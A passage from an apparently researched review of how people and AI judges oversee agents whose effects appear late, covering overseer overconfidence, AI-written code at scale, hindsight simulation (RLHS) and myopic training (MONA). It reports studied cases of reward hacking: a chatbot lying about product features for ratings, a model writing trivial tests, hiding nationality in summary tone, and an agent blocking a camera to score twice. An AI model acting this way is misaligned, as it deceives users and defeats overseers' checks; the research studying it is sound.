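Responsibility is at least as mixed in real software. A developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* thought the agents they used had probably been set up by another team. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits (recorded changes) that modify code written by agents. An overseer who blames whoever last changed a faulty file will therefore often blame a person for an agent's mistake, unless someone reruns the earlier versions.

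Overseers are also likely to be confident even when they are wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

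After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of this. Their confidence hardly changed and predicted whether they were right no better than before. Participants with better Python skills fixed more of the faults, but those who used AI agents more often did not. This fits the idea that approving an agent's work gives people little useful feedback, but the groups were small and participants rated their own skill.

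Their caution may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task's checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. But an overseer in the example approves hundreds of changes between an update and the first sign of trouble, which leaves much more time for caution to fade.

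Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn which AI advisers to trust with and without feedback. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, advisers that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without the answers, the always-right advisers persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong ones 48%, so people had not learned which advisers to trust. An overseer who gets results after eight weeks is somewhere between having immediate feedback and having none.

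Neither study found that confidence grows. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A more accurate prediction may be that overseers start out confident and stay that way until they see something go wrong. Even then they may not adjust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how corrective feedback can leave people's beliefs about an AI system unchanged, or change their beliefs but not how much they rely on it.

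| Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers discount approved changes with pending effects | Moderate, from people who steered | They allow for hidden faults while reports are still normal |
| They reward quick, visible gains | Moderate, including experienced managers | Their ratings match long-run results even with long delays |
| They miss slow accumulation when the trend looks good | Limited, depends on the question | They notice a growing total without a prompt |
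| They credit or blame the wrong action | Moderate if nobody can rerun the work, otherwise limited | They find the cause as often with late results as with early ones |
| They are confident without being accurate | Fairly strong for misplaced confidence, weak for growing confidence | Their confidence falls as the wait for results gets longer |

### Twice the output and a short wait

If overseers make these mistakes, companies that rely heavily on AI agents might see output rise first and faults rise later. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about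 90% of them. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

This is evidence against a collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against harm that appears slowly. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers had to fix bugs soon after completing AI-written changes, but they looked only 7 and 14 days ahead, so this check would have missed all 24 faulty changes in the example. The share of reversals had no such time limit, but AI's share of the code rose fastest after November 2025, so many AI-written changes were less than five months old when the study ended.

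Growth can also hide late reversals. Suppose developers reverse 2% of changes four months after making them, and the monthly number of changes doubles in that time. Reversals will equal only 1% of the changes made in the later month. If the failure rate had doubled to 4%, reversals would equal 2%, and the company would see no increase. Growth hides only faults that take months to surface, because the number of changes barely grows within days.

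Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. Developers may have been using AI to fix old bugs, or fixing new ones that AI had introduced. He et al. couldn't tell which, because they lacked the company's bug reports. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes more changes recognisable as bug fixes.

People meanwhile reviewed less of the code. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the number of changes grew 3.1 times. If those percentages describe the start and end of that growth, the number of changes per month without a human comment roughly quadrupled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024.

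At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to about 84% by the end, and these reviewers may have caught many of the problems people no longer looked for. The company's target counted completed changes, so it measured the extra output but not the less thorough human review. This fits the prediction about quick, visible gains, although managers may have known about the trade-off and accepted it.

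In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Using AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised commits (saved code changes) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, such as review. More new apps appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

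Someone who judged the tools by commits would therefore greatly overestimate how much finished software they produced. But the study doesn't show that any overseer made this mistake. It also had no direct measure of quality, so Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed more time to find them.

| Study | Measure | How long it waited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
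| He and colleagues | Share of changes that reversed earlier ones | No fixed period, but many AI-written changes were under five months old | Slight fall |
| He and colleagues | Bug fixes after AI-written changes | 7 and 14 days | No clear excess over other follow-up work |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software releases | Up to 30 weeks after adoption | 30% rise |
| Demirer and colleagues | Total use of new apps | Three months after launch | No rise |

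Better evidence that AI-written code is sound comes from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which covers more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix by a person, the researchers checked whether AI had written the previous commit to the same file. AI had done so less often than its share of all commits would predict, at 33% of the expected rate for Claude Code, 38% for OpenHands and 56% for Aider. The measure has no fixed time limit, so it can catch late faults. However, faults in recent AI commits have had less time to surface, and the count leaves out faults that agents fixed themselves. People may also have given agents easier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents did better on simple, low-risk tasks such as documentation.

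Even after a longer wait, an agent's work can be hard to judge. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* shows that code by one agent, Devin, can seem to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers measure it. In one project, 17% of 332 lines written by supervised agents had changed, compared with 93% of 296 human lines. In another, 73% of 30 agent lines had changed, compared with 1% of 1,068 human lines. A changed line wasn't necessarily faulty, either.

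*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) concludes that researchers know too little about how easy AI-written code is to maintain in the long term, because most studies have looked at its short-term characteristics. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers a longer period, checking whether problems that AI introduced remain in the latest version of a project. It finds these problems with software that recognises known kinds of bad code, so it could miss a choice like the decision to overwrite old addresses, which can be correct as code and still cause trouble months later.

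## Methods for judging AI actions whose effects come later

The overseer who approved the billing software's address design could not wait eight months to see whether it was sound. Researchers have tried to avoid such waits by simulating the later effects, training agents only on overseers' forecasts, and having other AI systems judge the work.

### Rating an answer after its simulated result

Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters usually judge advice when the conversation ends, so their ratings reflect how they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot's own words shape that expectation. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution.

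Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to after the purchase. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this in a shopping task:

1. The chatbot answers a customer's questions about three products. It can see their features, but the customer can't.
2. A second AI model, playing the customer, buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
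4. The second model compares two such episodes with the results in view, and training favours the chatbot's behaviour in the better one.

The researchers also used the method for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the shopping task, they scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for one small chatbot, Llama 2 7B.

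| When the rating took place | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In a further test, 200 people shopped with the help of a slightly newer chatbot trained in one of the two ways. At first the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight-trained one. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating was 2.65 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.71 for the hindsight-trained one. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the ordinary chatbot and 23% with the hindsight-trained one.

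RLHS resembles shortening the delay, which helped people in supply-chain games. But in RLHS the chatbot learns rather than the rater, so the rater doesn't have to work out why the advice failed.

### What the simulator leaves out

A purchase is easy to simulate because the product list already contains the result. Nothing accumulates, and later events don't affect the result. But a useful simulation of the billing software would have to include customers who move house and an auditor who asks about last year's tax.

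Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is good enough because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. The result with the smaller simulator supports this argument. But an agent that builds software also takes actions, and some may do harm that the simulator always leaves out. For example, if every simulation stops after a month, training doesn't penalize designs for failing in the second month.

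They also prove that hindsight comparisons approach the true difference between two policies as the simulation covers more time, but this can happen slowly. Suppose each week's results count for 0.99 times as much as those of the week before. A simulation of $n$ weeks can then miss up to $0.99^n$ of the largest possible difference between two policies. That is 92% for eight weeks and 70% for 35 weeks, which is about how long passes before the auditor's question. Reducing it to 10% would require simulating almost four and a half years. These are worst cases, but only if the simulator gets everything it covers right.

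Simulated users are another source of error. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the main effect but not the spread of people's responses. The spread matters for slow effects because the harm may come from a few unusual users, such as customers who move twice in one tax year. Only two of the 11 models reproduced the finding that orders in the beer game vary less when players can see one another's stock. The researchers tested older models without special reasoning modes, so newer ones may do better.

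### Good decisions that turn out badly

Seeing the result can also make a judgement worse. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse when it had turned out badly, even though they knew everything the decision maker had known. This outcome bias can have little effect in the simulated shop, where a television either has the feature or doesn't, but it can matter more for decisions about software, which involve more luck.

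Suppose one design always saves 40 hours of work, while a riskier one saves 50 hours in 95% of cases but loses 2,000 hours in the other 5%. On average, the risky design loses 52.5 hours. A rater who sees one simulated result of each will still prefer it 95% of the time, and training on those judgments will favour it. If the rater sees 50 simulated results of the risky design, there is a 92% chance that at least one is a failure. Simulating many results would therefore help, provided the rater judges the whole set and not just the most typical result. Liang and colleagues' tasks contain no rare, large losses, so their results don't show how well RLHS handles them.

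### Rewarding the forecast and ignoring the result

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) keep later results out of the reward to prevent agents from earning high rewards through a series of steps whose combined effect nobody wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn early steps that make later rewards easier to get, even if its overseer doesn't understand what those steps are for.

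MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Its reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, based on a forecast of how useful the step will be later. Rewards for later steps don't count, so the agent gains nothing by acting now to increase them.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and earns a reward if the program passes those tests. The overseer gives a small bonus for thorough tests because she expects them to be useful.

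| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate reward for correct tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overseer's approval | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Later reward for passing the tests | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total that ordinary training counts | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Total that MONA counts at the first step | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because the program will pass them all. Under MONA, the later reward for passing does not influence the first step, writing the tests, so training favours thorough ones.

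Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote both programs and the tests for them. An automatic checker rewarded the model for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones, although both versions of the model got the same feedback at each step.

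In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

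The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it recorded the block going in, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and score twice. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to do this. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to optimise further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a setting that produced good work without cheating.

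### What the forecasts cost

By design, an agent trained with MONA usually earns less reward than one trained on results. It is unlikely to learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise, such as the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them.

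An agent can do the intended task much less often when the approval comes from a trained model. With the best such model in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the agent did not cheat in the grid task, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% when the approval was perfect. These were small pilot runs, and the agent may have needed more training.

MONA also depends on the overseer having the foresight that people lacked in the laboratory. If the overseer in the table thought thorough tests were a waste of time and deducted 0.2 for them, the agent would learn to write easy ones. In Sterman's investment game, the best policy was to order nothing while the shortage was at its worst. Overseers who shared the players' misperceptions would disapprove of this, and the agent would learn to order too much, as the players did. An agent trained on results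 could discover the better policy.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could use prediction markets or whole research projects to improve their forecasts, but they warn against using the action's results. In one test, the agent wrote a loan summary, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. The simulated results in RLHS can also reward an agent for exploiting the simulation, although Liang and colleagues' short shopping conversations gave the chatbot little opportunity to learn such a strategy.

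MONA resembles advice at every step more closely than it resembles any other laboratory remedy. In the computer simulation of a learner looking for a goal, correct clues in every position helped, but a single clue often did harm. Under MONA, every step gets a verdict, but the verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct. In MONA's three experiments, the verdicts came from AI models or calculations, so the experiments don't show how it would work with human forecasters.

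### Language models play the beer game

An AI judge could read every line of an agent's work without getting tired. To judge actions with delayed effects, it would also need to keep track of effects that have not happened yet. Researchers have tested language models on a related skill by having them play the beer game, though this tests how models act rather than how well they judge actions.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 manage supply chains with a known range of customer demand. All four models gave less weight to orders already on their way than to stock, as people do. Using a stronger model in a single position above the retailer lowered that position's costs but raised the costs of the whole chain. Sharing every position's stock and backlog figures made orders steadier.

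More recent models differ a great deal. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four of them in a 40-day version of the game in which a typhoon might close a port. The models could see their outstanding orders every day. The table compares them with a rule based on the average of Sterman's human players. The last column shows how much more each chain cost in normal weather than one run by a simple rule that counts every outstanding order.

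| Player | Share of supply line counted | Extra cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0–27% | 77% |
| Rule based on human players | 34% | 116% |

Three of the four models counted more of the supply line than Sterman's players, but none counted all of it. The comparison with people is rough because Sterman's game was weekly and had different demand. The models ran with low reasoning effort and faced only ten demand patterns, so these figures may not show their best play.

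Warnings of a possible port closure, issued a week before the typhoon, raised average costs in all four chains, but the increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models. Sol, Opus and Sonnet ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a rule that prepared for the expected shortage. A judge that reacted this strongly to an uncertain risk might reject a sound design because of a remote danger.

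### Different orders from the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. On average, supply chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than those run by teams of students, and those run by Qwen-3 4B cost 77% less. But the standard deviation of costs across identical games was 45% of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average.

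Asking Qwen for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make its orders reliable. Even when customers bought four cases every week, its orders varied from game to game, and the differences grew over time and were larger closer to the factory. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy, so taking the most common answer mostly repeated its mistakes. An AI judge whose verdicts vary has a similar problem, because it lacks the consistency that let simple formulas beat clinicians.

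Two measures helped. The first was a guardrail that stopped each agent from spending more than a fixed budget, set at twice total customer demand. The second was training Qwen on simulated games with random demand. The most successful version of this training credited each order with the costs of the position that placed it, from the week of the order until the end of the game.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation (% of average) | Worst of 30 games |
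|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training on simulated games | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The spending limit lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen, the table implies a saving of 22%, but the paper elsewhere gives only 3%. The limit helps mainly by preventing extreme orders. However, the researchers set it knowing total demand, which a real company would have to estimate.

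The training succeeded in a game whose simulator calculates every delayed cost exactly, but developers don't have such a simulator for most software projects. How developers assign costs also matters. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position using only that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

### Failed work that reads well

The more direct evidence on AI judges concerns failures that an automatic check can detect at once. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model as a judge of records of customer-service tasks that the same model had performed. Success depended on whether the company's database was correct at the end, which the judge could not check. The judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts when given general instructions, and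 11.5% when given criteria developed from attempts whose true results were known.

The difference was only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true results did not improve significantly. The more useful finding is that the judge could accept a confident account of failed work. A stronger judge, or one that didn't share the agent's weaknesses, might do better.

The method for improving the criteria also needs known outcomes, which are scarce when effects take months to appear. A company could use finished projects, but an AI judge trained only on whether those projects passed their tests would learn to approve the design that overwrites old addresses.

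Finished projects would also allow a fair comparison of simulation, forecasts and AI judges. Researchers could take several hundred old design decisions whose effects appeared after different lengths of time, hide the outcomes, and have people and AI systems judge the decisions with and without simulated results. The projects would need to be private, because a language model's training data might include the outcomes of public ones. If simulation improved judgements about effects that appeared within days but not those that took a year, its success in the shop would be weak evidence that it helps in judging long-horizon agents.
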